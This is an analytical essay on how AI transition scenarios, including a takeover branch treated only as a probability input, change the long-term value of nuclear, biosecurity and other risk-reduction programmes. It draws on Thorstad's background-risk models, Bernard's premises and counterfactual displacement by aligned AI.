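The *Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* takes this idea further, arguing that little would be lost if humanity never spread into space, because other civilisations would take most of the same resources and use them about as well. It estimates that they would take 84% of the resources humanity's descendants would have used and create about 90% as much value with each unit, so roughly 75% of the value would be created anyway. It concludes that reducing extinction risk from nuclear and biological weapons has only a quarter of the long-term value it would otherwise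 have.

In the running example, the hypothesis lowers the total even more. D rises from 0 to 0.44, which is 75% of the average future's 0.59 and more than the 0.38 that the average saved world is worth. The total therefore falls from 0.00014 to about −0.00002. The reduction would be 75% if the programme saved worlds of average quality. The takeover branch becomes negative even though it contains no suffering, because the AI takes resources that a better civilisation might have used.

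This result assumes that all the value in the example comes from resources that others could take over, and that the 75% is right. Both assumptions are doubtful. Aliens would not replace the people killed in a nuclear war, so the hypothesis does not change the life-years calculation. The 84% also depends on an unusual way of making decisions, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about what exact copies of themselves elsewhere in the universe will choose, and therefore give extra weight to universes with many civilisations. The hypothesis's proponents say that anyone who counts only the effects their actions cause can mostly ignore it.

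A more cautious estimate of how common civilisations are lowers the 84% to 64%, which makes the running total positive again, but only about a tenth of its original size.

The proponents call the 90% a speculative guess. They base it partly on how little anyone can say about what aliens would value, which leaves little reason to expect aliens to do better or worse than humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to expect worse. They argue that the values people would hold on reflection probably depend on human culture and the human brain, so humanity's descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are. This raises the value of survival in the aligned and delay branches, but much less in the takeover branch, where the agents shaping the future may be no more likely than aliens to share human values.

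### How likely takeover would have to be

The Rethink Priorities team didn't need to settle any of this to answer the pessimistic argument. They replied that a 10% chance of an AI disaster leaves most of the value of other work intact, and the arithmetic is right if takeover has a value of zero. The remaining value falls steadily as takeover becomes more likely. The programme keeps half of its value when the probability of takeover is 50%, a tenth at 90% and a hundredth at 99%, so it keeps most of its value only when the probability is below 50%.

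The reply is weaker if takeover is worse than extinction. The table below shows the programme's value as a percentage of its value if takeover were impossible. Every row keeps the aligned and delay scenarios in their original ratio of 5 to 3.

| Probability of takeover | Takeover valued at 0.5 | Takeover valued at 0 | Takeover valued at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 64% | 50% | 21% |
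| 90% | 36% | 10% | −41% |

At a 10% probability of takeover, the reply holds even in the most pessimistic column. If takeover is as bad as the aligned future is good, the programme's value falls to zero at a probability of about 64%, and the reply fails completely. If takeover is instead valued at zero, the programme's value stays positive, but at a 99% probability it is so small that the programme would have to be extraordinarily cheap to be worth funding for its effect on the far future.

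In the table, takeover takes probability from the aligned and delay scenarios in proportion to their weights. But many people who fear takeover are making a claim about what happens if powerful AI comes soon, which doesn't change the chance of a slow transition. Suppose delay keeps its weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7 goes entirely to takeover, with a value of zero. The programme is then still worth 56% of what it would be if the whole 0.7 went to aligned superintelligence. A 70% chance of takeover can therefore leave more than half of the programme's value, as long as nuclear risk lasts for decades in the other 30% of worlds.

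## Worlds that reach aligned superintelligence: why surviving until then counts for so much

The running example uses the value of the future under aligned superintelligence as its unit, set at 1. How much good that unit represents depends largely on how long civilisation lasts after the transition, and therefore on how dangerous the world remains. If every later century is as dangerous as some people think this one is, surviving until the transition is worth much less than it seems.

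### If the risk never falls

The simplest model of this comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and the philosopher David Thorstad examined it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it, so the whole future is worth

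v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risk alone. It raises the probability of getting through the century by f × r. If humanity does get through, it gains this century, worth v, and then has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it, just as it did before. These add up to v/r, so

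value of the programme = f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. When risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects balance exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one more century.

A century of human existence with 10 billion people still contains a trillion life-years, enough to justify any cheap programme that cuts risk noticeably. But many arguments for existential risk work assume that tiny cuts in probability have enormous value, and in this model they don't. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth one life-year, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

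A nuclear programme lowers only one risk among several, so its value does depend on the total risk. If it lowers the total risk by d, it is worth d × v/r. The programme in the running example would lower extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points if it lasted all century. If nuclear war were the only danger, the total risk would be about 2% and the programme would be worth ten years of human existence. If the total is 20%, it is worth one year.

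Assuming that the future improves over time raises the value of reducing risk, but mostly when risk is already low. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk for several patterns of growth. If the Nth century is N times as valuable as the present one, the cut is worth half a century at a risk of 20% and 50 centuries at 0.2%. If the Nth century is N² times as valuable, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, the cut is still worth only about 60 centuries at a risk of 20%. Making the cut permanent doesn't help much either. A 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth five-ninths of a century if the risk started at 20%.

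### If the transition ends the danger

The result changes completely if the *time of perils* hypothesis is true, meaning that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level once humanity has survived this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations invent world-altering technology and that some learn to limit it in time while others perish.

Suppose the peril lasts only for this century, and that the risk per century then falls to a lower level, s. Humanity gains v/s by surviving, instead of v/r, so the same programme is worth

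f × r × v/s.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, a programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 20 centuries. It would be worth only a tenth of a century if the risk stayed constant. The present risk no longer cancels out of the calculation, so the programme is worth more when that risk is higher.

A longer peril weakens this effect, because a humanity that survives the present century still has to survive the other dangerous ones. If the peril lasts N centuries, the programme is worth

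f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the peril, which cannot exceed f × v. The rest is the benefit of reaching safety. The table shows Thorstad's results, in units of the value of one century, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the peril is 20% per century.

| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
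|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of the paper gives 160 for a peril of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this year. If both can expect a long life afterwards, the first should do a great deal to survive today. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left. High risk can therefore raise or lower the value of reducing it, depending on how long the risk lasts. By the formula above, the benefit of reaching safety is greatest when the risk per century is 1/N. Reducing risk is more valuable the higher the risk is if the period of peril lasts one century,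 but if it lasts ten, the value starts to fall once the risk exceeds 10% per century.

In the aligned branch of the running example, the peril lasts only five years, and the programme lowers the probability of extinction during that time by 0.0001. If aligned AI then brings the risk down to 0.1% per century, the programme adds about ten years of human existence in that branch. If the risk is still 20% per century after the transition, it adds about two weeks.

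Suppose that aligned AI lowers the risk to 0.1% per century, that the risk in a world without it stays at 20% per century permanently, and that centuries are equally valuable in both. Delay is then worth 0.004 instead of 0.3, and accounts for about 2% of the programme's total value instead of 64%. So anyone who accepts a figure like 0.3 must think that a world without aligned AI also has a fair chance of becoming safe, or that a safe future with aligned AI would not be very long.

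Thorstad doubts that risk will soon fall by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the optimistic cells of the table need. He considered three reasons why it might:

- Humanity could become wiser. It might, for example, unite under institutions that act for everyone. But the largest countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would make preventing extinction at most about 20 times as important to those in charge.
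- Richer societies could spend more on safety, as a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risk comes from new technology, and it assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.
- People could settle other planets. That would protect them against asteroids, but a hostile AI or an engineered pandemic could probably reach Mars as well, and settlements many light years apart are millennia away.

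He mentions a further possibility in a footnote, that AI might end the peril, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but he sets it aside as too difficult to deal with in one paper. It is the only possibility that matters for the aligned branch, so his doubts about the other three don't settle the question here.

### What background risk does to a published estimate

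An estimate that people have used to defend real spending shows the size of the difference most clearly. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost per life-year of spending $250 billion on biosecurity, assuming that this would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. To count the life-years at stake, they assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another million years, or 10,000 centuries. But something other than a pandemic could end humanity sooner. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, repeated the calculation with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, first for a permanent cut in biological risk and then for a cut in this century only. He thinks the second is more realistic, since spending today is unlikely to lower risk in distant centuries.

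| Biological extinction events expected per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk, cut lasts for ever | With 20% total risk, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.00014 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.00005 | $50 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.0000016 | $1,600 | $625,000 | $3.1 million |

The frequencies vary so much because they come from three different estimation methods. The best global health charities save a life-year for roughly $100. Three of the four original figures beat that benchmark or come close enough to look attractive, but none in the last column meets it.

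In every row, the cost rises by a factor of about 400 if the cut lasts forever and about 2,000 if it applies only to this century. The second factor is about 2,000 because the original estimate assumed that surviving this century was worth 10,000 centuries, whereas at a constant risk of 20% it is worth v/r, or five centuries.

If the transition makes the world safe, most of this correction disappears. If total risk is 20% this century but 0.01% per century from then on, surviving this century is worth about 6,300 of the original 10,000 centuries, and the $18 in the second row becomes $28 instead of $35,000. If there is only a 10% chance that the risk falls so far, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the cost is about $280. These figures depend on background risk after this century and barely on the risk during it.

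Thorstad applied similar reasoning to Nick Bostrom's famous claim that if 10^16 more people could live on Earth over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replied that this small-sounding reduction must apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century has to be below about two in a million. People alive today can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but have little control over the rest. The objection is fair if later risk stays high. If later risk becomes negligible on its own after the AI transition, lowering this century's risk lowers the cumulative risk by nearly as much.

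Thorstad also doubts that the future will be crowded. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That would greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction in a world that goes on much as it does now. The projection is less informative about the aligned branch, where medicine might change how long people live and whether they can have children late in life. Thorstad notes that there could also be digital minds designed to multiply.

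The value of preventing extinction also depends on how fast humanity expands. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. A million dollars spent on reducing existential risk then has a higher expected value than the same amount spent on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumed instead that each new settlement takes a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

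Thorstad published a later version of the paper in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects the conclusion that correcting these errors makes the case for reducing existential risk much weaker. The arithmetic seems right, and the disagreement is about whether a risk anywhere near 20% per century could go on for long.

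### Would aligned AI end the danger?

In *Charting the precipice*, written for Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) took up the possibility that Thorstad had set aside. He examined the view that existential risk work, above all on AI, is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else, and found that it rests on four claims: existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it; deploying aligned AI will bring the risk down to a very low level and keep it there; the future will then be very long, very large and good; and morality gives such a future overwhelming weight.

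He divided these claims into 18 premises. Five of them concern what aligned AI would do to risk:

1. Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. Bernard doubts that even very advanced AI could prevent a supervolcanic eruption, and thinks great-power war may be harder still, especially if AI speeds up arms races. Stopping engineered pandemics might require more surveillance than people would accept.
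2. It also protects humanity against any misaligned AI that someone builds later. This too might cost people some of their freedom.
3. It stays aligned indefinitely. Nobody corrupts it, and its goals don't drift away from those of humanity.
4. No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply does what its developers want.
5. No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

When a reader asked which premises he trusted least, Bernard said he was least confident in this part of the argument. He singled out the premises that AI could remove the other risks and that it could stay aligned almost forever. He found the premise that there are no unknown dangers the least plausible of the group.

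He illustrated how quickly doubts add up. If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 0.00038% chance. At 75% each, it has a 0.56% chance. He warned against taking these figures seriously, because the premises are correlated and some may not be needed. For instance, AI able to prevent pandemics and wars would probably be able to stop a misaligned rival too. But he concluded that a low probability was reasonable, and that anyone who relied on this argument alone would have to let a chance of less than 1% drive their decisions.

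That number is too low for the question here. Several of the 18 premises concern how dangerous AI is, such as the premise that misaligned AI will be much easier to build than aligned AI. Preventing nuclear war doesn't lose value if AI turns out to be safer than that. The aligned branch also assumes that someone builds advanced AI and that it is aligned at first. That leaves the five premises listed above. If each had a 75% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be 24%. Someone could still doubt that the future would be good, but that is a separate question from whether it would be long.

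The premises also don't have to be completely true. Suppose AI removes every known danger, but unknown ones leave a risk of 1% per century. The future is then worth 99 centuries, far less than the optimists hope for but about 25 times what it would be worth if the risk were 20% per century.

Bernard acknowledges that even a low probability of the risk falling may be enough to give survival a high expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries if the risk falls and five if it doesn't, so its expected value is about 105 centuries. Around 95% of that comes from the 1% chance. The longest possible futures contribute most to the average, so the chance that the risk falls can account for most of the value even for someone who thinks it probably won't.

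Bernard worries that this reasoning becomes *fanatical*, meaning that tiny probabilities of vast rewards override everything else. Whether it does depends on how small the probability is. Acting on a 1% chance is not strange. But at his illustrative 0.00038%, a safe future of 10,000 centuries would add only 0.04 centuries to the expected value. It would have to last about 1.3 million centuries to add as much as the five centuries that humanity can expect anyway. Refusing to base a decision on such a small chance of a very long future is not obviously a mistake.

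The length of the future matters most when we compare reducing these risks with work that helps people now, such as distributing bed nets. It matters much less when we compare nuclear work with AI safety work, since both aim to bring humanity to the same long future.

### Collapse and recovery

Thorstad's models and the running example count only extinction, but most catastrophes would leave survivors. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity and destroy modern industry, but the survivors' descendants might rebuild and reach the AI transition a few centuries late. In that case D, the value of what remains after the catastrophe, is well above zero.

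If survivors recover with probability q, and their future is then as good as humanity's would have been without the war, the expected loss from a collapse is 1 − q times the loss from extinction. With a 90% chance of recovery, it is a tenth as large. But a second civilisation could have worse prospects, because the first would have used up the most accessible coal, oil and metal ores. The second might therefore take much longer to become rich and safe, and might spend much longer with dangerous technology along the way. If its future is worth only half as much on average, the expected loss from a collapse is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, of the loss from extinction.

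It could also collapse again. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024) offers two calculators that allow for this. A user enters their beliefs about how civilisations rise, fall and recover, and the calculators estimate the chance that humanity will eventually achieve a secure interstellar existence, however many major catastrophes happen first. The difference between that chance before and after an event is the event's long-term harm, so users can compare extinction with lesser disasters on one scale. But the estimates depend on the user's beliefs, and there is hardly any evidence about how well an industrial civilisation would recover from a worldwide collapse. Even the population might not regrow, because birth rates in most rich countries have been too low for decades to keep it steady, although survivors in a poorer world might have larger families.

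Suppose a recovered civilisation faces the same three AI scenarios with the same weights, so that its future is worth 0.59 on average, as in the running example. With a 90% chance of recovery, D is 0.53. A collapse in 2029 then lowers expected value by 0.47 in a world that would have had aligned superintelligence in 2031. Only 0.06 of this comes from the chance that nobody rebuilds. Humanity loses the other 0.41 because its AI transition was about to go well, and now it has to go through another one that might not.

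A world heading for takeover gets a second chance in the same way, so the average loss from a collapse across all three branches is only 0.06. That figure leaves out the billions of deaths, which would be reason enough to prevent a collapse. The calculation also assumes that a recovered civilisation would handle AI as well as the present one, though a history of war and dictatorship might make it do worse.

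Collapse is so much more likely than extinction that even a small loss from each collapse can add up to a large part of the total expected loss. By the superforecasters' estimates, a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is about 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction. If such a catastrophe reduced the value of the long-term future by only 2% on average, it would add slightly more expected loss than extinction does. A programme that prevents nuclear war might therefore be worth about twice as much as its effect on extinction alone.

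### Does the effect of preventing extinction fade?

Another objection is that, although the future may be enormously valuable, preventing extinction soon does little to bring about the best versions of it. The formula Δp × V assumes that the probability removed from extinction spreads over all the other possible futures, including the very long ones. But that probability may mostly move to futures only slightly better than early extinction, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

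People who make this objection point to interventions whose effects can be measured, such as health programmes. These effects seem to fade within decades, or centuries at most, and nobody has clear evidence of one that lasts for ever. If the gain in probability shrinks exponentially as futures become more valuable, a programme hardly changes the chance of the best futures, so an enormous V adds practically nothing to its expected value.

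The answer starts from the way survival probabilities combine:

P(surviving to 3000) = P(surviving this year) × P(surviving next year, given this one) × …

If a programme raises the probability of surviving this year by 1%, it raises the whole product by 1%, unless one of the later probabilities falls. For the effect to fade completely, preventing extinction this year would have to make later extinction more likely among worlds that survive this year, by just enough to cancel the gain. There is no general reason to expect that. Similarly, preventing a death at birth adds decades to a child's life expectancy, even though birth takes up a tiny part of a life, because a baby who survives it has mostly ordinary risks ahead.

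Health programmes are also a poor guide, since they don't usually decide whether a whole population continues to exist. Saving a species from extinction is a closer comparison. Its effect could last as long as the species does, though nobody has followed a rescued species long enough to check.

The objection has some force in particular cases. Two countries that narrowly avoid a nuclear war in 2029 may fight one in 2030 over the same dispute. If 30% of the worlds that a programme saves perish soon afterwards in this way, the programme loses 30% of its value, which is a real loss but far from an exponential decline. And if every later century carries a 20% risk, the saved worlds will last only a few centuries on average. This is the constant-risk result again, and it follows from the assumption about later risk, without a separate principle that effects fade.

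In the aligned branch, a world that avoids a war in 2029 needs to survive only until 2031. If aligned AI then does roughly what Bernard's five premises require, it removes the dispute that nearly caused the war, along with the other dangers. By then, the programme's effect has had only two years to fade.

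## What an aligned AI would have done anyway

If aligned AI arrives in 2031 and would have built an asteroid defence, a permanent one that humans had already built makes no difference from then on, even if it still works in 2500. *Counterfactual displacement* is this loss of an intervention's later benefit because aligned AI would have removed the risk anyway.

### The formula

The *persistence* of an intervention, P, is the number of years for which it goes on lowering a risk. As before, f is the fraction of the hazard that it removes, h is the hazard rate and T is the number of years until the transition. Aligned AI then lowers the hazard rate from h to h′. If the probabilities are small, the intervention lowers the total probability of catastrophe by

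benefit = f × [h × min(P, T) + h′ × max(0, P − T)].

Here min(P, T) is the number of years the intervention works before the transition, and max(0, P − T) is the number of years it works afterwards. Without AI the benefit would be f × h × P, so the loss is

displacement = f × (h − h′) × max(0, P − T).

There is no displacement if the intervention stops working before the transition, or if AI leaves the hazard as it was.

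The benefit before the transition depends on h but not on h′. An AI that arrives in 2031 can't stop a war in 2029, so displacement doesn't reduce the value of surviving until the transition.

In the running example, the nuclear programme stops working when the transition comes. Suppose instead that it always lasts 20 years, and that aligned AI cuts the nuclear hazard by 90%. In the aligned branch, the programme still lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0001 in the 5 years before the transition, and it now lowers it by another 0.00003 in the 15 years after. This raises the branch's contribution from 0.00005 to 0.000065. But the delay branch now gets 20 years of protection instead of 50, so its contribution falls from 0.00009 to 0.000036. The total falls from 0.00014 to about 0.0001, because how long a programme lasts matters more in worlds where AI comes late.

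Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extended the model behind Thorstad's calculations and made persistence a variable.

### Five interventions on one scale

A permanent asteroid defence has no natural end, so the count has to stop somewhere, and 1,000 years will do. If AI removes the hazard after 5 years, the defence keeps 5 years of benefit out of 1,000, or 0.5%. A pandemic stockpile that expires after 5 years keeps all of its benefit. (A reader of the Rethink Priorities essay made the same point about bed nets, which last about three years. AI can undercut them only if it solves malaria before they wear out.)

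The table adds three more interventions, again with AI arriving after 5 years. The starting dates and lifetimes are rough guesses. If an intervention takes years to start working, only the years it works before the transition count, because AI displaces the rest.

| Intervention | Starts working | Lasts | Share of benefit kept if AI removes the hazard | Share kept if AI halves the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
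| Pandemic stockpile | at once | 5 years | 100% | 100% |
| Arsenal reductions | at once | 20 years | 25% | 63% |
| Asteroid defence | at once | 1,000 years | 0.5% | 50% |
| Emissions cuts | in 20 years | 300 years | 0% | 50% |
| Supervolcano research | in 10 years | 1,000 years | 0% | 50% |

Arsenal reductions can last for decades, but governments can let a treaty lapse and build new weapons. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions today helps for a very long time, but climate change is very unlikely to end humanity in the next five years. If AI removed the danger after that, the cut would have done almost nothing to prevent extinction, though it might still have prevented a good deal of other harm. But if AI is little help with climate change, as Clatterbuck suggested, h′ will be close to h and the cut will keep most of its value.

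AI could make supervolcano research redundant even if Bernard is right to doubt that it could prevent an eruption. If AI could reach the same results in a month, the human research would add nothing after that month. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the intervention keeps removing the same fraction, f, of whatever hazard remains. When AI would have done the same work, f falls to zero after the transition, whatever happens to h′. Research is especially likely to become redundant in this way, since AI might reproduce a finding much faster than it could stockpile masks.

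The percentages can mislead, because although the asteroid defence loses 99.5% of its benefit and the stockpile loses none, each provides five years of useful protection. If the two hazards were equally large and each intervention removed the same fraction of its hazard, they would be worth the same. Paying 200 times as much for the defence because it lasts 200 times as long would be a fair price in a world without AI, but far too much if AI removes the hazard in five years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar point about other slow investments, such as outreach to school and university students, which seems much less valuable if powerful AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

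### Events that erase earlier work

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) gives a more general account of how later events can cancel earlier work. It considers people who try to put the world into a better state, S, in the hope that it will stay there. For their work to have a lasting effect, S must persist once they reach it, and not-S must be a state that would have persisted without them. If the world would soon have moved to S anyway, their work only brought the improvement forward. Tarsney calls the persistence of not-S *complement persistence*.

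An *exogenous nullifying event* puts the world into a state S (a positive event) or into not-S (a negative event) whatever people did before, so their earlier work no longer makes any difference in expectation. "Exogenous" means that the choice of intervention doesn't affect how likely the event is. In Tarsney's main example, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation in the part of the universe that people could reach. A lethal pathogen would be a negative event, and the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth would be a positive one.

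Tarsney counts these events only from 1,000 years in the future, so he was not modelling the AI transition, but his idea applies to it well. If S is "the Earth has a working asteroid defence", aligned AI is a positive nullifying event, because it would give the Earth a defence whether or not people had already built one. But if S is "humanity exists", aligned AI is not a positive nullifying event, because people have to be alive to build it and it can't bring them back from extinction. So aligned AI can make an earlier asteroid defence redundant from then on, but it can't cancel the benefit of any extinction the defence had already prevented.

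The distinction matters a great deal in Tarsney's simplest model, in which humanity stays on Earth and every year has the same value, v. If a programme raises the probability of S by p, and nullifying events happen at a rate of r per year, the programme is worth about

p × v / r.

Tarsney deliberately used pessimistic figures, including the assumption that a million dollars buys a p of only 2 in 100 trillion. The programme then does more good than a top global health charity only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year. With a p of 1 in 10 billion and a future worth 100 times as much per year, r can be as high as 0.6%. But if aligned AI is likely within a few decades, its chance of arriving is several per cent a year, far above either limit. If its arrival nullified the benefit of survival, existential risk work would do much less good than the charity.

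Tarsney's method also allows for an uncertain arrival date. If nullifying events happen at random at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), so an intervention that lasts P years is useful for an average of (1 − e^(−rP))/r years. The table applies this formula to the three interventions that start working immediately, and assumes that AI removes the hazard completely.

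| Share of benefit kept | AI arrives in exactly 5 years | AI arrives at random, after 5 years on average | 2% chance each year that benefits stop counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic stockpile, 5 years | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| Arsenal reductions, 20 years | 25% | 25% | 82% |
| Asteroid defence, 1,000 years | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

The stockpile loses more than a third of its benefit when the arrival date of aligned AI is random. If the AI arrives early, the stockpile's last years are redundant, and if it arrives late, the stockpile provides no extra benefit because it has already expired. The asteroid defence outlasts almost any arrival date, so the benefit it gains from late arrivals offsets what it loses from early ones.

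The 2% comes from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which assumes a 2% chance each year that the world leaves the "current epistemic regime". The paper counts none of a policy's benefits after that point, because nobody could assess them. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament implied only 0.05 to 0.7% a year, but they covered just catastrophe and explosive economic growth, and other changes could also make the future impossible to assess. Ignoring later benefits for this reason doesn't assume that AI would have displaced them or that they are small.

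### The case for near-total displacement

Everything so far depends on how much aligned AI would lower h′, or how much of the work it would do itself. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) suggests that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into 5 to 10 years. As chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in optimism, and he admits that such claims from AI companies can sound like propaganda, but he gives detailed reasons for his.

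The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do 10 million years of human work every year. A hundred researchers who spend a decade on a problem do 1,000 years of work, which those copies could do in under an hour if they never had to wait for anything in the outside world.

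Amodei expects the clearest gains in biology. He imagines AI working as a biologist, analysing data, designing experiments and directing people and robots to run them. Perhaps more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and he thinks AI could make these discoveries at least 10 times as often. He points out that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long searches. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them at the same time. The evidence suggests that more intelligence would help a lot, although a discovery can look overdue only in hindsight.

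Aligned AI could also remove the existential risk from a disaster without preventing the disaster itself. The optimists whose view Bernard examined expect aligned AI to spread civilisation beyond the Earth, in which case a supervolcano would still be terrible but could not end humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise predicts that superintelligence would be able to reduce most other risks, and counts longer exposure to dangers such as synthetic biology as a disadvantage of delaying it.

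The case also holds if AI succeeds slowly. Amodei expects physical and human obstacles to hold AI back at first, but thinks it will find ways around many of them over time. If AI took 20 years after its arrival to remove the asteroid hazard, the permanent defence would keep 2.5% of its benefit instead of 0.5%. Slow deployment therefore preserves little of the value of the longest-lasting interventions. They keep most of their value only if AI never removes the hazard and never does the same work itself.

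### Politics, deployment and law

Amodei himself gives some of the best reasons for doubt. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments on people can take years or decades. More intelligence doesn't help much when the necessary data don't exist or when a system is too chaotic to predict. He adds that regulation or misplaced fear has held back technologies that worked well, such as nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

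Amodei adds that aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get around such obstacles. This limits displacement, because an AI that obeys the law has to wait for a regulator to approve its vaccine and for a parliament to ratify its treaty. Bernard worries that developers may have to give up some of an AI's abilities to make it safe. The AI in the aligned branch may therefore be less capable than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

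The Rethink Priorities team proposed a tentative framework for judging which problems AI could solve, with four questions:

1. On how many dimensions does success depend? The team lists innovation, culture, politics and law, and economics. The more of them a problem involves, and the more independent they are, the less likely it is that AI alone will solve it.
2. Does AI help on each of them? The team is most confident about innovation, especially where there are many possible solutions and a clear way to measure success. It also expects economic gains, but is much less sure about culture and politics.
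3. Does AI also help the other side? Nobody is trying to make malaria more resistant to drugs, but an authoritarian government can use AI as well as its opponents can.
4. How soon do the benefits arrive? AI has less chance to overtake a project that pays off in six months than one that pays off in 50 years, although some quick projects also have lasting effects, for example by changing how the AI transition goes.

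The team gave no formula, but a simple one shows how much the number of dimensions can matter. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of overcoming the obstacles in each of innovation and economics, and a 50% chance in each of culture and politics. If the four are independent, its chance of overcoming all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 20%. If AI otherwise leaves the hazard unchanged, h′ is on average 80% of h, and a permanent asteroid defence keeps about 80% of its benefit instead of 0.5%. If AI has a 90% chance on every dimension, the defence keeps about 35%.

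The dimensions probably aren't independent, since an AI persuasive enough to change public opinion would probably influence governments too. The combined chance could then be as high as 50%, even with the same individual chances. If the AI fails to remove the hazard, the human programme remains useful, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter.

### Vaccine design and nuclear disarmament

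Vaccine design does well on most of these questions. There are vast numbers of possible molecules, and tests can show which work. AI could also help factories produce the vaccine more cheaply. The difficult stages are clinical trials, which take time and need official approval, and persuading people to accept the vaccine. If the disease is natural, no opponent benefits from AI, but attackers could use AI to engineer a pathogen that evades existing vaccines. Bernard sees two ways AI could end that danger. Defence may turn out to be at least as easy as attack. If attack is easier, AI could stop people from using the weapons, but that brings back the problem of surveillance.

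An aligned AI may well make human work on vaccine design redundant, then, at least if the benefits of that work are many years away. It is less likely to do so for work on faster trials or public trust, and very unlikely to for a stockpile that people need next year. Whether AI will "solve pandemics" is therefore too coarse a question for choosing what to fund.

In nuclear disarmament, by contrast, innovation is a small part of the problem, though AI might help inspectors verify that a country has dismantled its warheads. Disarmament is hard mainly because governments want to keep their weapons while their rivals have them, and because voters and armed forces may see giving them up as weakness. Opponents of disarmament could also use AI, as could military planners trying to find a rival's missiles, which could make governments even less willing to disarm.

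AI might prevent nuclear war even if no warheads were dismantled, by helping rivals settle disputes or by making false alarms less likely. Much of the benefit of disarmament would then come about without disarmament. When applying the framework, we should therefore ask whether AI would reduce the risk by any means, as well as whether it would complete the particular project that people now use to reduce it.

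Deploying new technology is probably a smaller obstacle than politics. In the comments on the team's essay, a reader argued that once AI had designed an efficient way to produce alternatives to meat, investors could build many factories in parallel and meet demand within a couple of years. The team agreed that production capacity was not the main difficulty, and thought laws and people's willingness to switch mattered more. Investors could perhaps expand vaccine production as quickly, but they can't make a nuclear power sign a treaty.

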